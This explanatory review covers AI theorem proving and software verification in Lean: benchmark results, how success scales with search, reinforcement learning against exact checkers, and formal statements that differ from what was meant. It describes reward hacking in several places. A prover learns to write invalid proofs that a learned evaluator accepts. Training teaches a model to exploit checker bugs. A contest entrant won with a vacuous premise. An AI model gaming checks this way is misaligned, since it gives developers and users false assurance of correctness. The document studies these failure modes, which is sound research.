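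Opus 5.5 may have produced that result partly from memory, since the Verus proofs had been public since May and the model is newer. Memory is less likely to have helped in the main run, because no Lean proofs of these theorems existed before. But the model may still have seen the invariants in the Verus proofs, and finding the right invariant is often the hardest part.

The way Xie and colleagues built the benchmark also made a perfect score possible. They had a coding agent write most of the proofs. If it failed for 20 minutes, a human expert helped or took over, and if another 20 minutes were not enough, they discarded the problem. Every problem that remained therefore had a known proof that took fairly little effort to find. Theorems from real software would not come with that guarantee, and some would be false because the code has bugs.

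The agents also started from ready-made specifications and code. Lean checked the proofs exactly, but it did not check whether those specifications and programs had been translated correctly. Serbanuta and colleagues ran the translated versions of 105 programs on 19,555 test cases, and the outputs always matched. They validated 658 of the restated specifications with tests and reviewed most of the difficult ones individually, finding no errors. For 178 specifications that the tests could not cover, they reviewed only a sample of 40. The evidence that the proofs also apply to the original Rust therefore comes partly from tests and spot checks.

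### How success grows with search

Goedel-Code-Prover, which Li and colleagues published in March 2026, gives clearer evidence about scaling because they ran it with several budgets. It uses a small model (8 billion parameters) and splits each theorem into lemmas before trying to prove them. Lean checks that the lemmas together imply the theorem, and a testing tool tries up to 1,000 random inputs on each lemma to catch false ones.

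Among the splits that pass, the search prefers those whose lemmas look simplest. It measures the difficulty d of a statement by counting its logical and program operators. The score of a split of theorem G into lemmas L₁, …, Lₖ is

1 − (T / d(G)) · log(e^(d(L₁)/T) + … + e^(d(Lₖ)/T))

or zero if this is negative. The term with the logarithm is close to the difficulty of the hardest lemma, and T controls how much the other lemmas count. For a theorem with 18 operators and lemmas with 7 and 8, setting T to 1 gives a score of about 0.54. Counting operators is a crude measure, and it gave every one of ten human-written proofs from pure mathematics a score of zero. But on program verification it distinguished well between the tasks that the system went on to prove and those it did not.

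The table shows the results on Verina, a set of 189 introductory programming tasks. Each run had 30 minutes.

| Runs per task | Tasks proved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.1% |
| 10 | 46.0% |
| 20 | 57.1% |
| 32 | 68.8% |

The curve has not begun to level off by 32 runs, but it must soon. Li and colleagues found counterexamples to 23 of the tasks, so the programs in those tasks do not meet their specifications and no search can prove that they do. That leaves at most 166 provable tasks, about 88% of the total, and the system had already proved 130 of them.

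Across three benchmarks, Goedel-Code-Prover proved 62.0% of 427 tasks, while the best prover Li and colleagues compared it with proved 23.8% with 128 attempts. Two of the comparison provers stopped improving well before 1,024 attempts. The budgets were unequal, because a single run of Goedel-Code-Prover can involve thousands of model calls. Testing the same model with and without splitting gives better evidence that splitting helps. GPT-OSS-120B, which had no special training for this task, proved 20.1% of Verina by writing whole proofs and 44.9% with Li and colleagues' search method, though the search again had a larger budget.

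By October, stronger models could solve nearly all the tasks in these benchmarks. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, built EasyProver, a system in which an agent running on Claude Fable 5 can start other agents to work on lemmas or alternative approaches. The hardest proofs involved more than 300 agents. EasyProver proved or disproved all 189 Verina tasks and 597 of 600 tasks in a collection called NTP4VC.

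They then created a harder test, AEGIS, by having models write Rust solutions to programming problems, translating these into Lean and having another agent write statements about them. EasyProver proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000 statements (52.7%), with 30 minutes for each. It proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of those labelled explicit contracts, which presumably describe more of what a function must do.

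This success rate is lower than the perfect score on VeriContest, although both projects used short Rust programs and much the same translation into Lean. The time limit probably explains little of the gap, as nine in ten VeriContest proofs took less than nine minutes. Selection may explain more, because nobody had proved the AEGIS statements beforehand. Some of the 943 that EasyProver left unresolved may therefore be false, although the random tests had not refuted them. Ganguly and colleagues tested only one time limit, so we can't tell how many more statements EasyProver would settle with more time.

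### When the model also writes the specification

In one VeriContest task, the model gets only a natural-language description and has to write the specification, the code and the proof. The table shows GPT-5.5's results on each part and on the full task, with one attempt per problem.

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Code from the description | 97.51% |
| Specification from the description | 57.16% |
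| Proof, given the specification and code | 13.82% |
| All three from the description | 6.76% |

If success on the three parts were independent, the chance of getting all three right would be about 7.7%, close to the actual result. Proofs were the main obstacle in May, but the October results suggest this has changed, at least for problems like these. If proofs always succeeded and the other two rates stayed the same, the combined rate would rise to about 56%, and nearly all failures would come from specifications.

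An exact checker doesn't help with those failures. Lean and Verus will correctly accept a valid proof that a program meets a weak specification. To grade specifications, Xie and colleagues had to fall back on testing for most postconditions, checking that they accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones. These tests also require a correct program to produce the outputs, and someone who asks a model to write new software doesn't have one.

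Human review doesn't catch every weak specification either. The same kind of testing found 60 incomplete postconditions in the benchmark, about 6% of the total, even though experts had reviewed it during construction. One was for a problem that asks for the first and last positions of a value in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the value is missing. The postcondition did not exclude other negative numbers, so it accepted −9 and −8 as positions. A program could have returned that answer and still been proved correct against the specification.

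### Verifying real software

Several companies hope to use AI to verify software, as it has been used for mathematical proofs. Cade Metz of The New York Times reports that they include the startups &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence, along with Anthropic and OpenAI. They see the work as urgent because AI systems have become very good at finding and exploiting bugs. Experts can verify software by hand, but it takes years, and the companies hope to reduce this to hours or days. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who co-founded &Truth, argues that the methods behind the recent mathematical results can be applied to software too.

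Metz's main objection is that someone has to specify how an application should behave before anyone can verify it, and designers can't foresee everything that will happen once people use it. A conjecture often fits in a line or two, but a complete specification can be nearly as long as the program. In VeriContest, the median program has 33 lines and the median specification has 26. Reading the specification is therefore not much less work than reading the code, although it may be easier to understand because it doesn't have to include the steps for computing the answer.

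The benchmarks also leave out much of what real software contains. VeriContest excludes floating-point numbers and priority queues, and AEGIS excludes hash tables and programs that keep information between calls. Serbanuta and colleagues had to replace Rust's standard hash tables with simple lists in two problems, because the translated versions would have relied on unproved axioms. Most applications use such components throughout, and they also depend on a compiler, an operating system and hardware, any of which can make a verified program misbehave. In Lean's string-slicing flaw, for example, the compiled function did not match the definition used in proofs. People have verified a compiler and a small operating-system kernel, so these gaps can be narrowed, but few applications run entirely on verified parts.

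The objection is strong against the claim that AI will make whole applications free of bugs, but weaker against more limited guarantees. A proof that a program never writes outside its allotted memory would prevent a common type of attack, and the specification for this is short and much the same for every program. A proof that a fast program always gives the same output as a slow, simple one needs no new specification, because the slow program serves as the specification. Serbanuta and colleagues say they do not yet know how well their results will carry over to their customers' code, for which they have to write specifications from scratch.

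## Training on results that passed an exact check

A proof or program that passes an exact check solves one problem, and the model that wrote it can learn from it to solve others. A search attempts many problems, the checker keeps the right answers, and training on them makes the model more likely to write similar ones. This raises p, the chance that a single attempt is right and accepted. The next search solves problems that the last one missed, and those answers become training data too.

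### What a higher p saves

If the probability p that an attempt succeeds is 0.0001, a search needs 10,000 attempts on average to solve a problem. If training raises p to 0.01, it needs only 100. More sampling can't produce this saving, because each attempt takes as much compute as the one before. Training takes a lot of compute, but developers do it only once. If it took as much compute as ten million attempts, the savings would make up for it after about 1,010 problems of this difficulty.

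The simplest version of the loop, expert iteration, trains the model to reproduce the accepted proofs and then searches again. It had become the dominant way to train provers, according to He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures. In a popular method called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets a reward r of 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 otherwise. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each attempt according to its advantage:

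A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

If one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is about 2.65 and each failure's is about −0.38. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore learns least from the problems it most needs to learn from. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.0001, even a group of 32 has only a 0.3% chance of including a success. The model therefore has to raise p on a hard problem mainly by practising on easier ones.

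### What a flawed checker teaches

Wrong acceptances do more damage in training than in search. Suppose each attempt has probability p = 0.0001 of producing a right answer that the checker accepts, and probability q = 0.001 of producing a wrong answer that it accepts. Suppose training then multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor until the model no longer writes anything that the checker rejects. The ratio of right to wrong among accepted answers stays the same, so the model ends up right p / (p + q) of the time, or about 9%. The other 91% of its answers are wrong, but the checker accepts them all, so the training run would look like a complete success to the developers.

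Repeated sampling doesn't change q, but training raises it, possibly on other problems too. A model rewarded for the function that turns 2.5 into 2 may start converting numbers to integers in other exercises. Lean's kernel prevents this kind of mistake unless it has a bug that the model can reach. If the model happens to find such a bug, training will teach it to use the bug again.

### AlphaZero's self-play

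AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi through a similar loop, without any human games. Its network starts with random weights and plays against itself. At each position, the program runs a tree search and counts how often it tries each move. Move a's share of these tries is its search probability π(a), and the program picks its move according to these probabilities. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

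Training then adjusts the network's move probabilities P(a) towards π(a), and its estimate v of the position's value towards z. Apart from a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large, it minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log P(a)

The loop works because the search usually finds better moves than the network's first guesses, as it did in Braun's chess experiment. Training the network to predict the search's choices gives the next search a better starting point.

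A game's final result is exact, but it is a crude guide to individual moves, because a win counts in favour of the winner's blunders as much as its good moves. These errors mostly average out over many games.

Self-play also matches the difficulty to the program's strength. Both sides are equally strong, so even a program that starts out moving at random wins some games and learns from them. A theorem doesn't become easier for a weak prover, and if every attempt fails, there is no reward to learn from. But a program trained by self-play can miss weaknesses that it never exploits in its own games, as the ring attacks on KataGo showed.

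### AlphaProof

AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's approach to Lean. Google DeepMind (2024) announced it in July 2024 and described its methods in *Nature* in November 2025.

This training needs theorems at every level of difficulty, and people have written relatively few in Lean. DeepMind therefore used autoformalisation, the machine translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language, to produce 80 million statements, according to Nature Asia. The translations don't all have to be faithful. If a translated statement is false, Lean accepts no proof of it and the search wastes some computation. If it is true but differs from the original, a proof of it is still valid and the model can learn from it.

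AlphaProof then learns to prove these statements by reinforcement learning, with the result of Lean's check as the reward, so nobody has to supply the proofs. In its tree search, the remaining goals correspond to a chess position, tactics to moves, and a finished proof to a win. The search has no opponent, but a tactic can leave several goals, and the proof has to close all of them, much as a winning strategy has to answer every reply.

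AlphaProof also trains while it is trying to solve difficult problems. Particle.news' *Nature Publishes AlphaProof, DeepMind’s Verifiable Math AI Behind IMO Silver-Level Score* reports that the system generates many variants of the target problem and learns from them, which is called test-time reinforcement learning. A variant might be a special case or a version with an extra hypothesis.

Practising on easier variants of a theorem can make its proof easier to find. Suppose that the proof needs ten steps and the model has a 16% chance of finding each one. Then p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is about 10^(−8), and a search of practical size will almost never find a proof to learn from. A variant that needs only three of these steps takes about 240 attempts on average. If practice on such variants raises the chance per step to 50%, the full proof takes about 1,000 attempts instead of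 91 million. This only works if the variants need the same steps as the target, because practice won't supply an idea that none of them requires.

AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a system for geometry problems, together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. They solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. According to Nature Asia, AlphaProof's developers acknowledge its limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

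Separate training for each problem takes a lot of computation, roughly 500 chip-days per problem for AlphaProof's PutnamBench score. That score comes from a single compute budget, so it doesn't show how quickly success grows with computation.

### New solutions or more likely ones

Some researchers doubt that training of this kind lets language models solve anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained by reinforcement learning with the base models they started from. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, for example, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

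Training can raise a model's success rate with one attempt per problem but lower it with many. Suppose that training raises the chance of success per attempt from 0.1 to 0.9 on one problem but lowers it from 0.005 to 0.0001 on another. With one attempt at each, average success rises from about 5% to 45%. With 1,000 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model has less than a 10% chance of solving the second.

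Yue and colleagues conclude that the training concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already produce. On a set of competition problems, the base model could solve nearly all of the problems that the trained model could. The base model was also quite likely to write the trained model's solutions, though they tested this on only two problems.

Most of these results come from checking the final answer, which a model can get right by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school-level problems the models had solved. They found at least one answer with correct reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25, so luck explains little of the result on those problems. Their programming experiments used unit tests, which can also pass incorrect programs.

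In Lean, which rules out lucky guesses, He and colleagues found the same pattern. They gave a prover 32 attempts at each of 9,600 theorems, trained it with GRPO on Lean's verdicts, and tested it on 200 other theorems. The trained model did much better than the base model with up to 16 attempts per theorem, but worse with several hundred.

They traced this to which proofs the training reinforced. When a group of attempts contained several correct proofs, GRPO usually made the most common ones more likely, but almost never the rarest. Rare proofs matter most when the search makes many attempts. Suppose training multiplies p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, by 1.2. A theorem with p = 1/2 gains ten percentage points with one attempt and practically nothing with 512. A theorem with p = 1/512 gains almost nothing with one attempt, but with 512 attempts its chance of being solved rises from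 63% to 70%.

He et al. then gave rare proofs a larger reward. A correct proof earned 0.75 if it was the most likely of 32 attempts and 0.99 if it was the least likely. In a larger training run, this method, with twice as many updates per batch, raised the share of held-out theorems solved within 128 attempts from 83.1% to 88.8%. On MiniF2F, the share rose only from 49.2% to 50.6%. Another version of the same prover, which its developers had trained with ordinary GRPO, reached 51.2% on MiniF2F, so ordinary GRPO doesn't always reduce the share solved within 128 attempts. These proofs were short, and the results may differ for models that reason at length before writing a proof.

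Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a fall in overall coverage can hide real gains. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts would almost certainly solve it within 256, so more training on it can't improve coverage at 256 attempts. That training can, however, make the model's answers less varied and so reduce coverage on other problems. On two mathematics benchmarks, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised the average single-attempt success rate only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage at 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

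Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, though more problems went from solved to unsolved. The newly solved problems are weaker evidence than they sound, because a model with a 0.002 chance of success per attempt fails 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, and another 256 attempts without any training would then have a 40% chance of at least one success. A more convincing experiment trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, using their method, which penalises failures even when there is no success to compare them with. This raised coverage at 256 attempts above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

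The method developed from this result raised coverage at 256 attempts from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, a gain of three problems out of 30. On three larger benchmarks, the gain was at most 0.4 points. The experiments used only models with about 7 billion parameters and checked only final answers.

Other studies also find both gains and losses. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that after GRPO training, a model could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve, but it could solve 5.4% that the base model could not. Cai and colleagues raised coverage at 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. But their method includes some solutions from a stronger teacher model, so the gain did not come from reinforcement learning alone. Yue and colleagues had earlier found that learning from a teacher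 can extend what a model can solve.

Some of the evidence that ordinary training can reduce coverage comes from an experiment with exact checking, but most of the evidence that reinforcement learning makes new problems solvable comes from experiments that checked final answers. The improved method from He and colleagues does show gains when Lean checks the proofs, but the clearest figures are for 128 attempts.

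Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that, without outside exploration, training mainly changes how likely the model is to produce solutions it already samples. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly finds that training changes what a model writes without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. But *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that small improvements multiply over a long solution. In the ten-step example above, training added no new kind of step, but it made a proof that was out of reach easy to find. The model could already have produced that proof once in 91 million attempts, but that makes little difference to a search with a limited budget.

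With an exact checker, a search can also guard against lost coverage by giving half its attempts to the base model and half to the trained one. Lean accepts a valid proof from either, so on any problem this takes at most about twice as many attempts as using the better model alone.

### A learned substitute for Lean

Checking every attempt in Lean can take up much of the training time. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter prover on batches of 1,024 attempts. Each training step took about 1,050 seconds, including 420 seconds waiting for Lean. To save time, they trained language models on 4.84 million labelled Lean programs to predict Lean's verdicts.

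The evaluator has two stages. First, a model classifies a proof as valid or invalid. If it classifies the proof as valid, a second model predicts the goals and error messages that Lean would produce, and the evaluator accepts the proof only if this model predicts no error. The evaluator agreed with Lean on 87.8% of 68,932 proofs from three other provers.

During training, Lean and the evaluator ran at the same time. The evaluator finished after about 90 seconds, when Lean had checked about 43% of the attempts. The system used Lean's verdicts for those attempts and the evaluator's predictions for the rest. The table shows MiniF2F results after one pass through the training problems. Lean checked every proof in these tests.

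| Source of rewards | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved with 32 attempts | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 53.8% | 72.8% | – |
| Lean, 60-second limit per proof | 62.4% | 71.3% | 1,050 s |
| Lean and the two-stage evaluator | 62.2% | 72.4% | 720 s |
| Lean, 13-second limit per proof | 59.8% | 69.7% | 720 s |
| Two-stage evaluator alone | 59.0% | 70.7% | – |
| Lean and the first-stage model | 57.6% | 70.3% | – |
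| Lean and a much smaller classifier | 48.4% | 63.1% | – |

Combining Lean with the two-stage evaluator cut the time per step by 31% and worked about as well as Lean with the longer limit. A second run gave similar results (62.7% and 72.1%). The advantage over Lean at 32 attempts could still be due to chance, because there was only one Lean run to compare with.

Training the evaluators took about 740 GPU-hours, and using them saved about 130 in each run of the prover, so they reduce total compute only after about six runs. Developers with far more processors for running Lean may gain less.

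The 13-second limit shows that false negatives can do more harm in training than in search. Lean accepted no invalid proofs in that run, yet the prover did worse than when it was trained with the evaluator, which wrongly accepted many proofs. A search that rejects a valid proof can try again, but training treats the proof as a failure and makes the model less likely to write it. Even a 60-second limit rejected many valid proofs. When Milikic and colleagues rechecked 870 of the proofs that had timed out, this time with a ten-minute limit, Lean reached a verdict on 797 and accepted 58% of those. The evaluator had accepted four-fifths of the valid ones.

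The prover also learned to write invalid proofs that the evaluators accepted. The share of invalid proofs that the two-stage evaluator accepted rose from 17.8% at step 25 to 25.7% at step 125 and 28.9% at step 250. For the first-stage model alone, it rose from 37% to 74%. The small classifier accepted over 99% of invalid proofs by step 125, and the prover trained with it ended up worse than before training.

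In this experiment, training still worked with an evaluator that accepted about a quarter of invalid proofs, while Lean supplied 43% of the verdicts. The results in the table come from about 170 steps of training, and longer training could do more harm, since the error rate was still rising at step 250. Milikic and colleagues suggest updating the evaluator with Lean's verdicts during training but have not tested this.

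On harder problems, fewer of the attempted proofs would be valid, so a larger share of the proofs the evaluator accepted would be invalid. In one large sample of training attempts, 64% of the proofs were valid, and the evaluator accepted 85% of the valid proofs and 12% of the invalid ones. About 93% of the proofs it accepted were therefore valid. If only 1% of the attempts had been valid, the same error rates would have made 93% of the accepted proofs invalid.

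The evaluator can also choose which proofs Lean checks first, in which case its mistakes only waste time. On undergraduate-level theorems where at least one of about 27 attempts was valid, the first proof Lean checked was valid 57% of the time when the evaluator chose it and 48% of the time when it was chosen at random.

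## When the formal statement is not what was meant

A sound checker can certify the wrong thing. Lean's kernel can't check whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant to prove, or whether the formal proof follows the argument in an accompanying paper. A long search is likely to find any easy way to satisfy a badly written statement.

In a December 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Violeta Hernández distinguished such errors from tricks that get Lean to accept a proof of False. Those tricks put the formal theorem in doubt. If the formal statement is not what was meant, the theorem still holds, but people may draw the wrong conclusion from it.

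| Error | What the accepted proof establishes | What people may wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| Premises that nothing can satisfy | Nothing about any actual object | The conclusion holds in ordinary cases |
| A definition that differs from the usual one | The claim under the formal definition | The claim under the usual definition |
| A weaker theorem | The weaker theorem | The stronger theorem in the headline |
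| A different proof of the right theorem | The theorem | The argument in the paper is correct |

### Premises that nothing can satisfy

Lean accepts this theorem:

`theorem vacuous (n : Nat) (h₁ : n < 5) (h₂ : 5 < n) : n = n + 1 := by omega`

It states that any natural number both less than and greater than 5 is equal to the next number. The tactic `omega`, which handles whole-number arithmetic, proves this by deriving a contradiction from the two premises, since anything follows from a contradiction. The statement is *vacuous*, meaning it is true only because no number meets its premises. In Lean, a proof of "if P then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, so if P has no proof, the function never has to produce anything.

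The proof contains no `sorry` and needs no unusual axioms, and comparator would accept it if the challenge file contained the same statement. The contradiction is obvious with only two premises, but a reader could easily miss it among dozens of conditions spread over several files.

A contradictory axiom does more damage than a contradictory premise because it affects every theorem that relies on it. The Ethereum Foundation warns of this in a review of Lean proofs about SP1, a system for proving that a program ran correctly. Those proofs use four axioms of their own.

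A false premise reportedly decided a July 2026 contest in which the security firm zkSecurity invited people and AI agents to design circuits. A circuit here is a system of equations that lets someone prove the result of a computation without revealing its inputs. Among the circuits that came with a Lean proof of correctness, the one with the fewest variables and equations won. Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen (2026), in *zk.golf*, explain why the proof needed two parts. The first part shows that every solution of the equations meets the specification. On its own this would be useless, because the single equation 1 = 0 has no solutions and so passes for any specification. The second part therefore shows that the equations have a solution for every permitted input.

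Both parts are "if" statements, however, so a premise that is always false makes both true of any circuit, including 1 = 0. According to the news item *zksecurity launched a lean4 challenge to formally verify zk circuits*, an entrant called QED Audit took over the leaderboard by making the premise false everywhere. The item is second-hand, and its writer was not sure of the details. It also doesn't explain how an entrant could change the premise when the organisers had fixed the assumptions about the inputs. If the account is right, Lean correctly accepted useless theorems about circuits, and the organisers had seen the danger of equations without solutions but overlooked it in the premises.

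### Definitions with unexpected values

Every function in Lean has to return a value for every input, so Mathlib supplies defaults where ordinary mathematics leaves an expression undefined. Dividing 1 by 0 gives 0, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers. Lean therefore accepts a proof that 1/0 + 1 = 1, which would be meaningless in a textbook. Experienced users know these conventions and work around them.

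Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give an example in which a default value hides a mistake. Suppose a text defines n as the smallest natural number for which x₁ + x₂ = n has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such number, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution. Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so a Lean translation can set n to 0 without an error and then prove theorems about it.

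Mistranslations can also affect whole books. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues recount that Lean users soon disputed this. Meta had counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalised, but Jack McCarthy could not find one of these without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and found that the project had proved exactly the results already in Mathlib. These comments don't cover all 26 books, but they suggest that Meta's safeguard was weak, since the project relied mainly on other AI systems to judge whether the translations were faithful.

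### Erdős problems solved on a technicality

A statement can also be too easy because the original problem was loosely worded. Erdős problem 728 is about whole numbers a, b and n, where a and b are each at least some small fraction of n. It asks whether there are infinitely many cases where a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)! and a + b exceeds n by more than a constant times log n. The problem is trivial as worded, because if b = n, the two products are equal and a + b exceeds n by a, which is far more than required. Mathematicians agreed that Erdős could not have meant this and added the condition that a and b stay a fixed fraction below n. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, Harmonic's Lean prover, solved the corrected problem.

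Problem 124 caused more confusion. It concerns several whole numbers, called bases, that are each at least 3 and for which the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 add up to exactly 1. The question is whether every large enough number can be written as a sum of powers of the bases, using each power of each base at most once. Aristotle proved in late 2025 that it can, and news spread that AI had solved a problem open for decades.

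The difficulty depends on whether the list includes the zeroth power of each base, which is 1. If it does, a short argument works. For any number x, the powers of d below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), and summing over the bases gives at least x − 1. Each power in the list is therefore at most one more than the sum of all the smaller ones, so every natural number is a sum. Without the zeroth powers, the total is smaller by 1 for each base and the argument fails. Aristotle solved the version with zeroth powers, but Erdős and three colleagues had posed the harder version without them in a 1996 paper. The easier version appears in Erdős's own later papers, so the mismatch was not a translation error.

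When a search covers a large collection of open problems, such loopholes can account for most of its successes. Suppose that 4% of 600 open problems have a statement with an easy loophole, which is about the share of incorrect statements that Aleph found in PutnamBench. If a search finds every loophole and also solves 1% of the correctly stated problems, it reports 24 technicalities and about 6 real solutions. Four-fifths of its successes then leave the intended problem unsolved, even though every proof is valid in Lean. A benchmark that also accepts disproofs, such as FrontierMath Erdős, can count a true conjecture as disproved if its formal statement omits a condition.

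### A Navier–Stokes theorem with two proofs

Mathematicians knew that OpenAI's difficult Navier–Stokes paper was worth studying because Lean had verified the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. But Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean proof differs from the one in the paper.

When an AI system translates a proof into Lean, it typically revises its draft until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem. The draft doesn't have to keep the original argument, and if that argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

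In a small test, GPT-6 Astra was asked to translate a faulty proof into Lean. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored this expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). GPT-6 Astra used the correct one and returned a valid Lean proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result could easily have concluded that the original proof was sound.

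One mismatch between the paper and the Lean code in the Navier–Stokes work concerns functions on a torus, which is a square whose opposite edges are joined. The paper solves an equation Nφ = F, where N gives the rate of change in one fixed direction. It bounds the solution's derivatives up to order m in terms of the derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

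The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. A smooth function on the torus is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k. Four derivatives are enough by the following count:

- If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of its wave at frequency k is at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^(−m−4).
- Solving the equation can multiply this by up to a constant times 1 + |k|.
- Taking m derivatives of the solution can multiply it by about |k|^m.

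Together these give at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^(−3). In two dimensions the sum over all frequencies is finite whenever the exponent is below −2, so the bound holds. The Lean proof uses a ready-made lemma that needs an exponent of −4, so it requires one more derivative.

The Lean theorem is weaker, so it does not verify the paper's estimate. But F is smooth, meaning it has derivatives of every order, so Lean still verified the final theorem despite the extra derivative. The count above also suggests the paper's estimate is right.

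The paper and the Lean proof also differ in one of their bounds and in how they prove it. To prove that two solutions with the same starting conditions are identical, the paper bounds a quantity that involves the pressure far from the centre of the fluid. Its bound depends on the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and neither bound clearly implies the other. The paper uses a published theorem about Riesz transforms, which are operations that help to recover the pressure from the velocity. The Lean proof uses a simpler fact about them, which requires an extra derivative. This was probably a sensible shortcut, since a published theorem that Mathlib lacks can take a great deal of work to formalise.

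Bastounis and colleagues argue that the paper needs the same peer review as any other, because Lean has checked a different argument. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen told Hindustan Times that he thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI said that its models might have found two distinct proofs. The final theorem therefore stands. Mathematicians who want to learn from the proof or reuse its lemmas will rely on the paper's intermediate results, which are less certain.

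### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can be a perfectly faithful translator. Their theorem is about texts that define something without showing that it exists. They compare the translator's task with the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program.

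They imagine a textbook that picks a polynomial p from a long list, defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, and makes an elementary remark about n. If no such n exists, the remark is meaningless, and a faithful translator must refuse to translate it. When k is at least nine, every computer program has a polynomial p for which the equation for n has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n. With that p, the textbook's n exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.

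Even a machine that could answer every halting question would not be enough. It could test the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, but if the program stopped on all of them, the testing would never end. Bastounis and colleagues add further layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition to get problems that more and more powerful hypothetical machines cannot solve, without limit. They base their informal claim that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem on this result.

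The theorem rules out a translator that always either translates or refuses such texts and is never wrong, but it allows one that sometimes reports that it can't tell. Such a translator could also make the existence of n an explicit premise, or ask the author to prove it. A human referee would do much the same, since a textbook that uses n without showing that it exists has a gap in its argument. Mathematicians face the same limit as machines, because they have no known method for deciding all of these cases either.

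This limit also does not explain the errors found in practice. A reader can see that one estimate has m + 4 and the other m + 5. When asked about each of the two Navier–Stokes passages, GPT-6 Astra described the mismatch in just over three minutes. The theorem of Bastounis and colleagues shows only that translation by guessing and checking must sometimes fail on specially constructed texts, although they conclude that it is "doomed to mistranslate". Experiments are needed to find out how often it fails on ordinary papers. Similarly, provers have become very good at finding proofs even though no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary statement has one.

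### Yang–Mills and the wording of the prize

The dispute over OpenAI's Yang–Mills result is about whether the theorem is the one the prize requires. Yang–Mills theory is the framework physicists use for the forces other than gravity. The Millennium problem requires a rigorous construction of the quantum theory in four dimensions (the existence part) and a proof that the theory predicts no massless particles (the mass gap part). On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved existence. The company said that the ordinary proof dated from 9 September and the Lean version from 16 October, as quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a blog post by Peter Woit of Columbia University.

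OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five physicists led by David Gross. They declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They had checked that the Lean formalisation, about a million lines long, corresponded to the existence part of the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page ordinary proof.

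Woit replied in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that it is simply untrue that the result solves half of the prize problem. His objection concerns a restriction in the official problem description by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten. Physicists approximate the theory, for example on a grid, and hope that ever finer grids lead to a definite limit. A technique called compactness can prove that some selection of the approximations approaches a limit without showing which limit it is. In the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …, for example, half of the terms approach 0 and the other half approach 1. Under the official description, a compactness proof counts as a solution only if other methods establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap or the axioms that a quantum field theory should satisfy. Critics say that OpenAI's proof relies on compactness and establishes too little about the limit to count.

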